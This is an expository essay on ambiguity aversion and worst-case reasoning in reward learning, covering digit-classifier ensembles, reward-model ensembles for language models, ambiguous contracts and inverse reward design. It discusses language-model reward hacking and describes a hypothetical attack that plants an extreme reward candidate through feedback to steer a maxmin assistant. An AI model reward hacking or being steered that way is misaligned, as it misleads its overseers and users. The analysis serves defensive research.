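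In another version, the agent could again ask for help, but asking earned a reward of 0.05 when a signal showed that help was available and a penalty of 1.22 when it was not. The cautious agents asked much more often than the others when help was available and never when it was not. But caution hurt performance more in this version. When judging one image at a time with help available, 1-of-20 named only 84% of the familiar digits correctly, compared with 99% for 10-of-10.

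The last task was a driving game. A car moves at a speed from 0 to 3 along a two-lane road with a ditch on either side. It earns 1 point for each space forward, loses 2 for each ditch space it crosses, and loses twice its speed if it hits an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but afterwards they also appeared on the road.

Only some networks extended the obstacle penalty to obstacles on the road. At a speed of 3, driving into an obstacle on the road earns 3 if there is no penalty and 3 − 6 = −3 if there is. Changing lanes uses up one space of movement, so it earns 2. If we count only the reward from that step, an agent that averages over the networks changes lanes only if more than one network in six extends the penalty, while a maxmin agent changes lanes if even one network does.

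As expected, the agents that averaged almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious ones drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. They could do this because the training data included obstacles and penalties for hitting them. If an agent had never seen an obstacle, its networks would have learned no penalty that they could apply to unfamiliar images.

### Letters that look like digits

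When 1-of-20 judged letters one at a time, it took almost every O for a 0, most I's and L's for a 1, most S's for a 5 and most Z's for a 2. It usually asked for help on most other letters.

The agent would have given the same answer for the letter O however cautiously it weighed these networks' predictions. If all 2,000 networks predict a reward of 1 for calling the letter a 0, the lowest predicted reward is also 1. The agent can detect that an image is unfamiliar only if the networks disagree about it.

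Mohammedalamen and colleagues defined no rewards for letters, so whether the answer is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. Someone sorting postal codes might want an O read as a 0, but someone entering serial numbers would not, and the training data doesn't show which of them the agent is working for.

### The case for refusing to weight the extensions

In these experiments, training determined which reward extensions the agent considered and in what proportions. A designer could instead list the extensions without giving them weights.

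One reason to refuse is that no feedback would correct the weights. If the agent has the wrong probability for red in Ellsberg's urn, it can correct it by drawing enough balls. But if it puts a weight of 30% on one way of extending the reward to boots, that weight stays at 30% however many boots it sees, because it never observes the reward for a boot.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, studied this problem with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room but observes rewards only in the left half. The problem is formally unsolvable because no policy is best under every reward function that fits what the robot can observe. For example, one such function might reward leaving the plants on the right dry.

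The other reason is that equal weights depend on how the designer counts the candidates, as they did with the shades of yellow in Ellsberg's urn. Suppose a cleaning robot finds handwritten pages on the floor. It was trained on wrappers and toys but not pages, and three ways of extending its reward to pages fit that training.

| Action | Pages are trash | Pages are belongings | Only a clear floor matters | Average | Worst case |
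|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them away | 9 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Put them on the desk | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 | 3 |

With equal weights, the robot throws the pages away. If someone trains one more network that also treats pages as belongings, throwing the pages away averages (9 + 0 + 3 + 0)/4 = 3, while putting them on the desk averages (3 + 4 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3.5, so the robot now puts them on the desk. The worst cases are still 0 for throwing them away and 3 for the desk, so a maxmin robot puts the pages on the desk with or without the extra network, as Milnor's axiom about duplicates requires.

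A Bayesian can reply that the two copies should split one weight, getting 1/6 each, which would bring the averages back to 4 and 3.33. This works if the designer can recognize copies. But networks are seldom exact copies. Two might agree about these pages and disagree about printed ones, and it is not obvious whether they should count as one candidate or two.

The argument from duplicates supports refusing to assign weights more strongly than it supports the maxmin rule, because an agent that minimizes its worst-case regret is also unaffected by duplicates. Of these two actions, that agent would throw the pages away, since doing so has a regret of at most 4, while putting them on the desk has a regret of 6 if they are trash.

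### The case against

A single extreme candidate can determine what a maxmin agent does. Suppose the list also includes a strange extension that treats paper on a desk as a fire hazard, giving −10 for putting the pages on the desk and 2 for throwing them away. The worst case is now −10 for the desk and 0 for throwing the pages away, so the maxmin robot throws away pages that may be someone's only copy. With a weight of 1%, the strange extension would lower the average value of the desk only from 3.33 to 3.20.

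The rule has this weakness because it ignores how many candidates agree, which is also why duplicates don't affect it. A rule that discounts the strange extension because only one network in a thousand has it must count the other 999, and copying a candidate can then change its choice. A designer therefore can't guard against both strange extensions and duplicates with a rule that depends only on how many candidates agree.

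Choosing which candidate reward functions to admit may also be as arbitrary as weighting them. For any action in an unfamiliar situation, some reward function fits all the training data and makes that action the worst one available. If the designer admits every such function, the agent has no basis for choosing any action, like Cohen and Hutter's most pessimistic agent without its mentor. The designer therefore has to leave some functions out, which has the same effect as giving them zero weight.

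A defender can answer that making a yes-or-no judgment is easier than choosing a probability. People who disagree about whether "pages are belongings" deserves 30% or 60% may all agree that the fire hazard is absurd. This is a fair point about clear cases, but in borderline cases the maxmin rule turns a small doubt about whether to admit a candidate into a large difference in what the robot does.

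The claim that nothing can guide the weights is also too strong. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that a robot with a single learned reward model watered the plants in the right half of the room almost as well as those in the left. The plants looked the same, and the obvious inference that watering was good in both halves was correct. A robot that gave equal weight to the hypothesis that watering on the right is bad would have let half the plants die.

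They then added cacti, which should not be watered, to the right half only. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, although its input marked them as different. In another test, the robot could learn about cacti on the left but met new kinds of plant on the right. A 1-of-10 policy over 500 reward models watered some of the new plants only about a fifth as often as a policy using a single reward model did, and it watered the familiar plants somewhat more.

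A designer could get evidence about how much weight to give each network by leaving some familiar cases out of training, such as all the sevens, and then checking which networks extend the reward to them correctly. This would help only if the unfamiliar images the agent later meets resemble the cases left out, and a boot looks much less like the other digits than a seven does.

### A belief behind the worst case

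The agent in *Learning to Be Cautious* does rely on a prior. Mohammedalamen and colleagues say that each network acts like a sample from a posterior with an "implicit prior". Their training method makes some reward extensions common and others very rare, and 1-of-20 depends on how common each one is. An extension that 100 of the 2,000 networks share appears in about 64% of draws of 20, but one that only two networks share appears in 2%, so the agent almost ignores it.

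The agent's caution depends on this prior. A reward function could fit every digit perfectly and still assign a reward of 0 to asking for help on a boot. If a maxmin agent had that function in its set, help would be worth 0 in the worst case, and the agent would have no reason to prefer it. Training rarely produces such a network because, according to the 2021 version, it usually favors small weights. Asking for help gives the same reward for every digit, so the weights that would make the predicted reward for help depend on the image shrink toward zero, and the network predicts 0.25 for boots too.

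An experiment with less data supports this explanation. Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained networks on only 1% of the digits. These networks had not learned that help gives a steady reward of 0.25, and lowering k no longer made the agent more cautious. With 10% of the digits, lowering k made the agent more cautious again, and the effect was stronger than with all the digits.

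The agent is therefore averse to risk over a belief about rewards, which is hard to distinguish from ambiguity aversion by looking at its choices. The average reward over the worst 5% of the networks equals the lowest expected reward over all distributions that give no network more than 20 times its original share. An agent that maximizes this average therefore follows the maxmin rule, with a set of priors built around a belief. But it doesn't have the supposed advantage of refusing a prior, because its set of priors changes when someone adds duplicate networks.

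Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe a similar connection for language models. They value an answer at

−β log E_P[exp(−r/β)]

where P is the belief about its reward r, and β sets how far an imaginary adversary can move away from P. This equals the lowest value, over all distributions Q, of the expected reward under Q plus β times the relative entropy of Q from P. Hansen and Sargent's robust control uses the same kind of penalty. When β is very large, the value is the average, and as β approaches 0 it becomes the worst case. For the robot and the pages, with equal weights on the networks, the formula gives:

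| β | Throw away | Put on desk | Throw away, with duplicate | Put on desk, with duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (average) | 4 | 3.33 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.30 | 1.51 | 3.46 |
| Near 0 (worst case) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The duplicate affects every row except the last. The weights stop mattering only in the limit, where the result depends entirely on which candidates have nonzero weight.

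### Ensembles of reward models for language models

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Developers fit a reward model to human feedback and then train the language model to get high scores from it. With too much of this training, the language model produces unusual answers that score well but are not good. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers could instead train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and trust a high score only if all of them give it.

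In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami and colleagues report that the last two, the cautious rules, reduced reward hacking. Also in 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models share some of their errors. They also found that the minimum can do worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

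The minimum is still in use. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to a method that trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model. But recent evidence gives little reason to prefer it to the average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems and used five reward models to choose among them. For 44 of the problems, at least one answer was correct. Choosing by the minimum score gave a correct answer to 13 problems, compared with 12 for the average and 9 for the best single reward model. The one-problem difference between the minimum and the average is not meaningful, and with so few correct answers the test could not have detected a modest advantage for either rule.

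Afrin and Shihab also proved that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the reward models share. Suppose five reward models each give an answer 8 points. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and all five models may have overrated it. The scores are the same in both cases, so neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing disagreement can help. The agent that read an O as a 0 had the same problem.

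Shared errors also limit what a larger ensemble can achieve. If J reward models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat better, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like errors that the others share.

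Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a matching result for training. If reward models have independent errors that average to zero, a language model trained on the average of n of them approaches the quality it would have reached with the correct reward, and the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the language model closer to what the biased reward favors.

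Using models from different developers may not be enough to avoid this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained on the average judgment of four models: itself, a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral. Its accuracy on math problems rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the scores the judges gave it kept rising.

These results concern the average, but the minimum has the same weakness. It protects the agent only if at least one member of the ensemble gives the bad answer a low score. Including such a member may therefore matter more than how cautiously one combines the scores. Consistent with this, Afrin and Shihab report that Eisenstein and colleagues showed ensembles work better when their members already differ before they are fine-tuned into reward models.

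A designer can also penalize unfamiliar answers directly, without measuring disagreement among reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a network to predict a single reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network's predictions are worse on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. They then had a language model write up to 512 answers to each math problem and picked the one with the highest adjusted score.

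| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Lowest penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder math | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The table shows the accuracy with 512 answers per problem. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on answers to grade-school math problems. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked better. The penalty needs no list of reward extensions, but the designer has to decide how large to make it and which answers count as typical. The penalty probably wouldn't have caught the letter O either, because an O looks like a typical 0.

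## Contracts kept deliberately vague: how an adversary can use ambiguity

In a market or an attack, someone may create the agent's uncertainty on purpose, unlike in the last section's examples of the boots and letters. If an adversary who gains from the agent's losses can set the unknown odds, preferring known odds is good strategy. But if the agent always prefers known odds, anyone who controls which odds it knows can steer its choices.

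### When someone else fills the urn

Suppose the person who pays out on Ellsberg's urn also fills it, after hearing the agent's bet. The urn must contain 40 black balls, but this opponent can divide the other 80 between red and yellow in any way. If the agent bets that the ball will be red, the opponent puts in 80 yellow balls. If it bets that the ball will be either black or yellow, the opponent puts in 80 red ones. The four bets then have the same values as under the maxmin rule.

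However, this agent does not need the rule, because it makes both of Ellsberg's choices by maximizing expected utility against an opponent whose move it can predict. It also does not violate the sure-thing principle, because that principle applies to comparisons between bets on the same urn, and here each bet leads to a different urn.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that many of the bets people meet outside the laboratory resemble this game. They also cite a theorem by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues that, under mild conditions, every ambiguity-averse agent behaves as if an adversary were setting the odds. This behavior makes sense when there really is an adversary. In an experiment by Yoram Halevy, 96% of the participants who could combine the odds of a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who could not were averse to it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude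 that more skilled people are better at recognizing when the habit of assuming an adversary does not apply.

How cautious the agent should be depends on the probability, m, that an opponent controls the urn. If red and yellow are otherwise equally likely, a bet on red is worth (1 − m) × 10/3 and a bet on black is worth 10/3, so even the slightest suspicion makes black the better bet. But a slight suspicion justifies giving up only a little expected value. With 39 black balls and 81 others, a bet on black is worth 3.25 and a bet on red is worth 3.375 × (1 − m), so red is better unless m is above 3.7%. A maxmin agent that considers every possible urn bets on black whatever m is, even if the person filling the urn wants it to win.

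An opponent who cannot change the odds may still know them. Suppose the urn is equally likely to contain any number of red balls from 0 to 80. A seller who has looked inside offers a ticket that pays 10 if a red ball is drawn, for a price of 3. The seller profits on average only if there are fewer than 36 red balls. If the seller makes the offer only in those cases, the ticket is worth about 1.5.

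An agent with a single prior would refuse this offer but buy the same ticket from a seller who knew no more than it did, since the ticket would then be worth 3.33. A maxmin agent with the widest set would refuse both sellers. The economist Richard Zeckhauser, whom Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite, thinks investors tend to be too trusting when the other side knows more and too cautious when the other side is equally ignorant. So the good reason for caution is what an opponent knows or can do. An agent gains nothing from such caution when it is merely unsure whether it will rain, because it has no opponent.

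### A contract that does not say what it pays for

An opponent can also exploit an agent that assumes the worst about what it doesn't know. In *Ambiguous Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023) study an employer who deliberately leaves a contract vague. The worker knows which payment rules the contract might mean, and judges each action by the rule that would pay the worker least for it.

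In a simplified version of their first example, an agent inspects machine parts, half of which are sound. Checking a part properly costs the agent 10 and leads it to report "pass" or "fail" with equal chance. It could also pass every part or fail every part without looking, which costs nothing. The employer sees only the reports, so pay can depend only on them. Pay cannot be negative.

No single payment rule makes proper checking the agent's best choice. If the employer pays a for "pass" and b for "fail", checking earns the agent

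(a + b)/2 − 10

on average. Always giving the better-paid report earns the larger of a and b, which is at least (a + b)/2. Checking is therefore always worse by at least 10.

Now suppose the employer announces that one of the two reports pays 22 and the other pays nothing. The employer has already written down which one pays, but will not reveal it until the work is done.

| What the agent does | If "pass" pays 22 | If "fail" pays 22 | Worst case | Average |
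|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks properly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes everything | 22 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Fails everything | 0 | 22 | 0 | 11 |

A maxmin agent checks the parts because each possible rule makes one of the shortcuts worthless, while proper checking produces both reports and earns the same under either rule. The employer pays 11 per part on average and could lower the average to just over 10, leaving the agent almost nothing for its effort. An agent that considers the two rules equally likely takes a shortcut instead and expects to earn 11.

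Dütting and colleagues prove which actions each kind of contract can get a worker to choose. An ordinary contract can get the worker to choose an action unless some mixture of other actions would produce the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, for less effort. A vague contract can get the worker to choose it unless a single other action would produce those outcomes, with those probabilities, for less effort. In the inspection example, tossing a coin to choose between the shortcuts produces the same reports as proper checking, but neither shortcut does so alone. Dütting and colleagues also require every rule in a vague contract to cost the employer the same if the worker does as intended. Otherwise, the worker could guess that the employer had chosen the cheapest rule.

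Suppose the worker has n possible actions, including doing nothing, and no outcome is a loss for the employer before wages. A vague contract can then earn the employer up to n − 1 times as much as the best ordinary contract. If some outcomes are losses, that ratio has no upper limit.

Some of this gain can come at the worker's expense. In another of their examples, a worker can do a job in two ways that cost 10 or a third that costs 11, and the employer receives 21 from any of the three. An ordinary contract has to pay 20, because for less the worker would switch to a cheaper method that has a one-in-ten chance of costing the employer 200. This leaves the worker with 10 and the employer with 1. Under a vague contract, a maxmin worker uses the third way for an average payment of 11, so the employer keeps 10 and the worker nothing. The worker loses 10, and the two together lose 1 because the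 job costs more to do.

A vague contract does not always leave a maxmin worker worse off. In a different example, the worker gets 0 and the employer 3 under the best ordinary contract, while a vague one gives them 0.2 and 4 because the employer can afford to pay for more productive work. A designer who is also the employer might want an agent with this weakness, since it will do checking that no ordinary contract could get it to do. But anyone else who can set the agent's terms could exploit the weakness to get demanding work from it.

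### Tossing a coin between the shortcuts

The agent could also protect itself by tossing a coin for each part, passing it on heads and failing it on tails. This earns 11 on average under either rule, so its worst case is 11, compared with 1 for proper checking. The agent can work this out without assigning a probability to either rule.

Dütting and colleagues prove that the defence works in general. If the worker can randomize and judges each mixture as a whole, then for every vague contract there is an ordinary contract that gives both sides the same payoffs. The proof applies the minimax theorem to an imaginary game in which the worker picks a mixture of actions and the employer picks a payment rule. In the inspection example, no contract, vague or ordinary, would then get the parts checked.

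Howard Raiffa made the same point in 1961 about tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or yellow in Ellsberg's urn, a strategy that wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains.

Economists still dispute whether such a toss removes the ambiguity, because the agent can reconsider once the coin has landed. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent is about to pass a part without checking it. The worst case for passing it is 0, while the worst case for checking is 1. If the agent judges its options again at this point, it checks the part, and it would do the same after tails. The toss can therefore work only if the agent keeps to its plan.

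Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rule would make the agent carry out its plan, but only by changing its set of priors after the toss. Dütting and colleagues cite the economist Sophie Bade's condition that agents should not update their beliefs on signals that are independent of their environment. An agent that meets this condition cannot use the toss to escape the contract. A program that stores its plan and carries it out can escape, unless the employer can predict its random numbers, as the predictor in the two-question bet could.

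### Vague messages and hidden prices

Information can be vague on purpose too. In *Ambiguous Persuasion*, Beauchêne, Li and Li (2018) describe a drug company that wants a doctor to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a generic. Suppose a drug that works is worth 10 and one that fails is worth 0. The brand-name drug always works but costs 4 more, and the generic has a 20% chance of failing. The doctor values the generic at 8 and the brand-name drug at 6, so she prescribes the generic.

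If the doctor has a single prior, the company can commission a study that favors its drug, but even the best design gets her to prescribe that drug only half the time. If she follows the maxmin rule and updates each prior separately, the company can get her to prescribe it every time. It publishes a result without saying how to read it, so "positive" may mean that the generic works or that it fails. Whatever the result, she now thinks that the generic might be certain to fail. Its worst case is therefore 0, so she chooses the brand-name drug. She has learned nothing about the generic, and her choice leaves her 2 worse off on average. The company has deliberately caused the same kind of dilation as in the earlier coin example.

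A doctor who kept to her first plan would be safe, because before the study she values always prescribing the generic at 8 under either reading, and so would plan to ignore the result. Cheng (2020), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, proves that the sender gains nothing from ambiguity when both sides follow the maxmin rule and the receiver keeps to her plan.

A sender who is less averse to ambiguity than the receiver can still gain from ambiguity. Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024) show in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* that this never happens when the receiver has only two actions, as the doctor does. They also find that the receiver can end up worse off than if the sender had said nothing, but only if she abandons her plan. In their main example, ambiguity makes both sides better off than the best unambiguous message would.

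*Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices* (Bose and Renou, 2011) applies the idea to several people at once. The designer of an auction or a tax system can first send participants ambiguous messages that make their beliefs about one another vaguer. This can get everyone to report truthfully under rules that would otherwise reward lying. Bose and Renou note that this works only if the participants are dynamically inconsistent in some way.

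A seller can exploit a maxmin buyer without any messages. In *The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms*, Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2012) study a seller who commits to one of several pricing rules and hides which one. For example, a buyer who values a painting at 90 might claim to value it at only 50. Under one rule she would get it for 50, but under another she would get nothing. Her worst-case gain from lying is therefore 0, no better than if she told the truth and paid 90. A buyer who really values the painting at 50 gains 0 under either rule, so hiding the rule does not deter her.

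Di Tillio and colleagues show that if buyers' valuations can fall anywhere in a range, the seller can take the buyers' entire gain from trade. They suggest that secret reserve prices at auctions may serve this purpose. However, Bose and Renou point out that the buyers in this model do not randomize.

### Planting an alarming candidate

None of these papers is about learned rewards, but their reasoning suggests a similar attack. Someone could plant an extreme candidate in the agent's set, like the one that treated paper on a desk as a fire hazard. The attacker would need a way to add it, for example by submitting feedback that one of the agent's reward models will fit.

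Suppose a hospital's assistant decides whether to text patients about their appointments. Not texting has a reward of 0 under every candidate. Two honest candidates give texting a reward of 10 and 6. An attacker then gets a third candidate admitted, which treats every text as a serious invasion of privacy and gives it −50. The worst case for texting falls from 6 to −50, and a maxmin assistant stops. An assistant with a single prior, which gives the planted candidate a weight of w and splits the rest equally, values texting at

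8 × (1 − w) − 50 × w = 8 − 58w

and stops only if w is above about 14%. The attacker therefore has to make the alarm fairly credible to it, whereas the maxmin assistant only has to admit the candidate.

The size of the planted penalty matters in different ways to different agents:

| Planted reward for texting | Maxmin agent | Agent that minimizes its worst-case regret | Weight above which a Bayesian stops |
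|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Stops | Continues | 89% |
| −5 | Stops | Continues | 62% |
| −50 | Stops | Stops | 14% |
| −5,000 | Stops | Stops | 0.16% |

The maxmin agent stops for any penalty. The agent that minimizes regret stops once the penalty exceeds 10, the most it could lose by not texting. A small penalty is unlikely to stop the Bayesian agent, but an attacker who can name any number can stop it with a large enough one. So a single prior is a good defence only if something also limits how large the rewards can be.

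With a single planted candidate, the attacker can also choose what a maxmin agent does instead, however many actions there are. Let v be the lowest reward that any honest candidate gives to the action the attacker wants. If the planted candidate gives it a reward of v and every other action less than v, the agent will take the action the attacker wants.

Randomizing does not help here, because a planted candidate can lower the payoffs of all the unwanted actions at once. Any mixture that includes one of them therefore has a worst case below v. The inspector, by contrast, could hedge because each payment rule made a different shortcut worthless.

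### Testing candidates and limiting their range

A designer can test candidates before admitting them, but checking that they fit past feedback is not enough, because a planted candidate can agree with all the feedback about familiar situations and differ only on texts to patients. The designer could also require a minimum share of the reward models to support a candidate, as the k-of-N method does in effect, so that the attacker would have to influence many models instead of one. But this test would also exclude a true warning that few people can give, such as one from patients whose violent partners read their messages.

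Human reviewers could judge each candidate on its merits. Suppose they wrongly admit one planted candidate in a hundred. An attacker who submits 100 different candidates then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and with 300 the chance is 95%. One may be enough to change a maxmin agent's choice. Stricter reviewers would make fewer such mistakes but reject more true warnings. The designer could instead accept candidates only from a few trusted people. This keeps strangers out, but the agent then cannot learn about harms that those people have overlooked, and learning about such harms may be why the designer wanted several candidates.

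The other remedy is to limit the rewards a candidate can assign. If no reward can be lower than −5, the Bayesian assistant keeps texting unless the planted candidate has a weight above 62%, and the assistant that minimizes regret keeps texting whatever the weight. The maxmin assistant still stops. To prevent that, the designer would have to rule out every candidate that ranks texting below not texting, which would decide in advance whether to text. The limit would also make the other two assistants underestimate serious harm. If a text really could do harm worth −50, they would treat it as only a tenth as serious.

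Dütting and colleagues identify the exact restriction that stops an employer from gaining by being vague. For any two payment rules the contract might mean, one must pay at least as much as the other for every outcome. For example, an employer might promise the worker a fixed share of revenue without saying how large it is. The lowest possible share is then the worst case for every action, so the worker acts as if the contract had stated that share.

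Applying this restriction to rewards would defeat most of the purpose of having a candidate set. One candidate would give the lowest reward for every action, so the agent would behave as if it had a single reward function. It could no longer use different candidates to guard against different mistakes.

The restriction would not keep out the planted candidate either. The honest candidates give texting 10 or 6, the planted one gives it −50, and all of them give not texting 0. The planted candidate is never higher than the others, so it meets the condition, and because it is the lowest, it would determine what the assistant does.

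## A robot that meets lava: is the candidate set a belief or a safety limit?

The attacker in the hospital example changed what the assistant did by adding one candidate to its set. Even without an attacker, something has to determine which candidates are in the set. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a robot works out for itself which rewards its designer could have meant.

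In their example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target on a grid, staying on dirt paths and off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on her training maps. None of the maps has lava, so her reward does not penalize it. A robot that takes the reward literally and later meets lava has no reason to go around it.

### Inferring what the designer meant

The robot treats the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward the better the resulting behavior is, by her true standards, on the training maps. Its belief about her true reward is

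P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the list of weights that Alice wrote, one for each terrain, and w is a candidate for the weights she wants. The list φ̃ gives the average number of squares of each terrain that the robot crosses on the training maps if it follows w̃. The constant β measures how reliably Alice picks good rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every reward she could have written, where φ lists the average square counts if the robot follows that reward. Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it.

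For example, suppose the training map has a dirt path of 6 squares and a shortcut of 2 dirt and 2 grass squares. Each dirt square costs 1. The robot thinks a grass square might cost 1 or 3, with equal probability. Alice could have written a reward that leads to the path or one that leads to the shortcut, and she wrote the first. With β = 1, the probability that she would do so is

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 12% if grass costs 1

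e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 88% if grass costs 3

The robot is now 88% sure that the penalty for grass is 3, but its belief about lava stays at its prior. Neither route crosses lava, so every possible weight on lava explains Alice's choice equally well.

### Planning for the worst

Suppose the robot then finds lava on a direct route of 5 squares, while the way around takes 9. Each square takes 1 point off the robot's score, and the lava might add −10, 0 or +10.

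| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −15 | −5 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| Around it | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that gives the three candidates equal weight drives through the lava. Averaging over the candidate rewards is the same as planning with their average, so the robot's uncertainty about lava doesn't affect its plan. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) infers rewards in a similar way but plans with the average, and acknowledges that this ignores the uncertainty.

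Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of candidates wᵢ from the robot's belief and had it choose the path ξ with the best worst case:

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of (min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ))

They also tried taking the minimum separately at each step, much as the digit agent could judge one image at a time, and this worked much better. They suspect this is because avoiding a terrain then requires only one candidate in the sample that rates it badly, whereas the first version requires a single candidate that rates every dangerous terrain badly.

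The robot therefore has a probability for each candidate but does not use it to choose a path. Once it has drawn the sample, a candidate that appears ninety times counts no more than one that appears once. The probabilities affect only which candidates enter the sample. A candidate with a probability of 1% has a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10, a 63% chance in a sample of 100 and a 99% chance in a sample of 500. The robot becomes more cautious as the sample grows, although its evidence has not changed.

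On test maps that were 5% lava, this robot entered the lava less often than one that took Alice's reward literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for lava, one grass and the other target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided the lava when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. Both robots did worse when her reward depended on a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

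Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the cautious robot would also avoid good things that Alice forgot to mention, such as a pot of gold. It can also fail if none of the rewards it considers is close to the true one.

### Putting rewards on one scale

The false advertisement showed that a worst case over rewards depends on where each reward has its zero. It also depends on each reward's units. Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B, and someone multiplies the second candidate's rewards by 4.

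| Action | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 2 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The multiplication does not change any of the preferences that candidate 2 represents, even those between gambles. But it makes a maxmin agent switch from B to A, because A's worst case rises from 2 to 6 while B's stays at 3.

Other rules have the same problem. An agent that averages the candidates equally prefers A by 4 to 3 before the multiplication and B by 7.5 to 7 afterwards. An agent that minimizes its greatest regret also switches from A to B. For the averaging agent, multiplying a candidate by 4 is the same as giving it four times the weight. So even an agent that assigns no weights to its candidates depends on the units someone chose for each reward, which act much like weights.

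*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) makes a related point about learning rewards from demonstrations. Any behavior can look nearly optimal if the reward is shrunk enough, so we can compare how well different rewards fit the demonstrations only if the rewards are on the same scale. Scale also matters when engineers train language models on several rewards at once. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes a training method whose results do not depend on the units of each reward, and proves that this is not true of GRPO, the method it modifies.

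A maxmin agent treats the zero point as a default and leaves it only for an option that is better under every candidate. For example, if B is the zero point, A is worth 3 under candidate 1 and −1 under candidate 2, so the agent chooses B. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses regret, which needs no zero point because it stays the same when a constant is added to a reward.

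Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three zero points:

- The robot's starting position. A robot that is very unsure then tends to stay where it is.
- Its average behavior in training. It then tries to behave as it did on the training maps.
- A measure of all the paths available. It then looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

The second worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expect the right choice to vary with the situation. Economists often set the reward of one reference action to zero, a simpler method that *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

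None of these zero points fixes the units, but the lava robot's designer could fix those too, because the robot's candidates largely agree about familiar terrain. She could set standing still to 0 and reaching the target on a standard map to 1 under every candidate, then express the harm from lava in those units. This would be harder for the assistant asked to write a false advertisement, since its candidates differed on how much truthfulness matters even in familiar cases.

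### Two readings of the set

The candidate set could represent the robot's beliefs and contain whatever the evidence has not ruled out. The set should then shrink as evidence comes in, the robot should value information, and the objections about incoherence over time need an answer.

Or the set could be a safety limit, like the maximum load posted on a bridge. The posted load depends on both the engineer's estimate of the weight at which the bridge would collapse and how much risk the engineer is willing to accept. Nobody raises it just because an overloaded truck got across.

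Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that sets of priors do not behave as beliefs. In Savage's theory, an agent makes the same choices whether it plans for every possible piece of news in advance or waits for the news, updates its probabilities and then chooses. They think Savage's probabilities can be called beliefs because of this consistency. With a set of priors, the two methods can lead to different choices, as they did at the two-stage urn.

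They also quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who observed that it makes sense to ask an expert about probabilities but not about what one's tastes should be. By this test, the lava robot's set is partly a belief and partly a taste. A geologist could tell the robot what lava does to machines, and Alice could tell it whether she minds. But no expert on lava could say whether to draw 10 candidates or 500, because that depends on how much risk Alice will tolerate.

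Kosoy's argument that planning for the worst case secures guarantees combines the two readings. The set represents a claim about the world, which can be true or false, but the designer takes the minimum over it to get a guarantee. The lava robot's calculation guarantees that Alice loses no more than 9 when the robot goes around, but only if her true reward is in the robot's sample.

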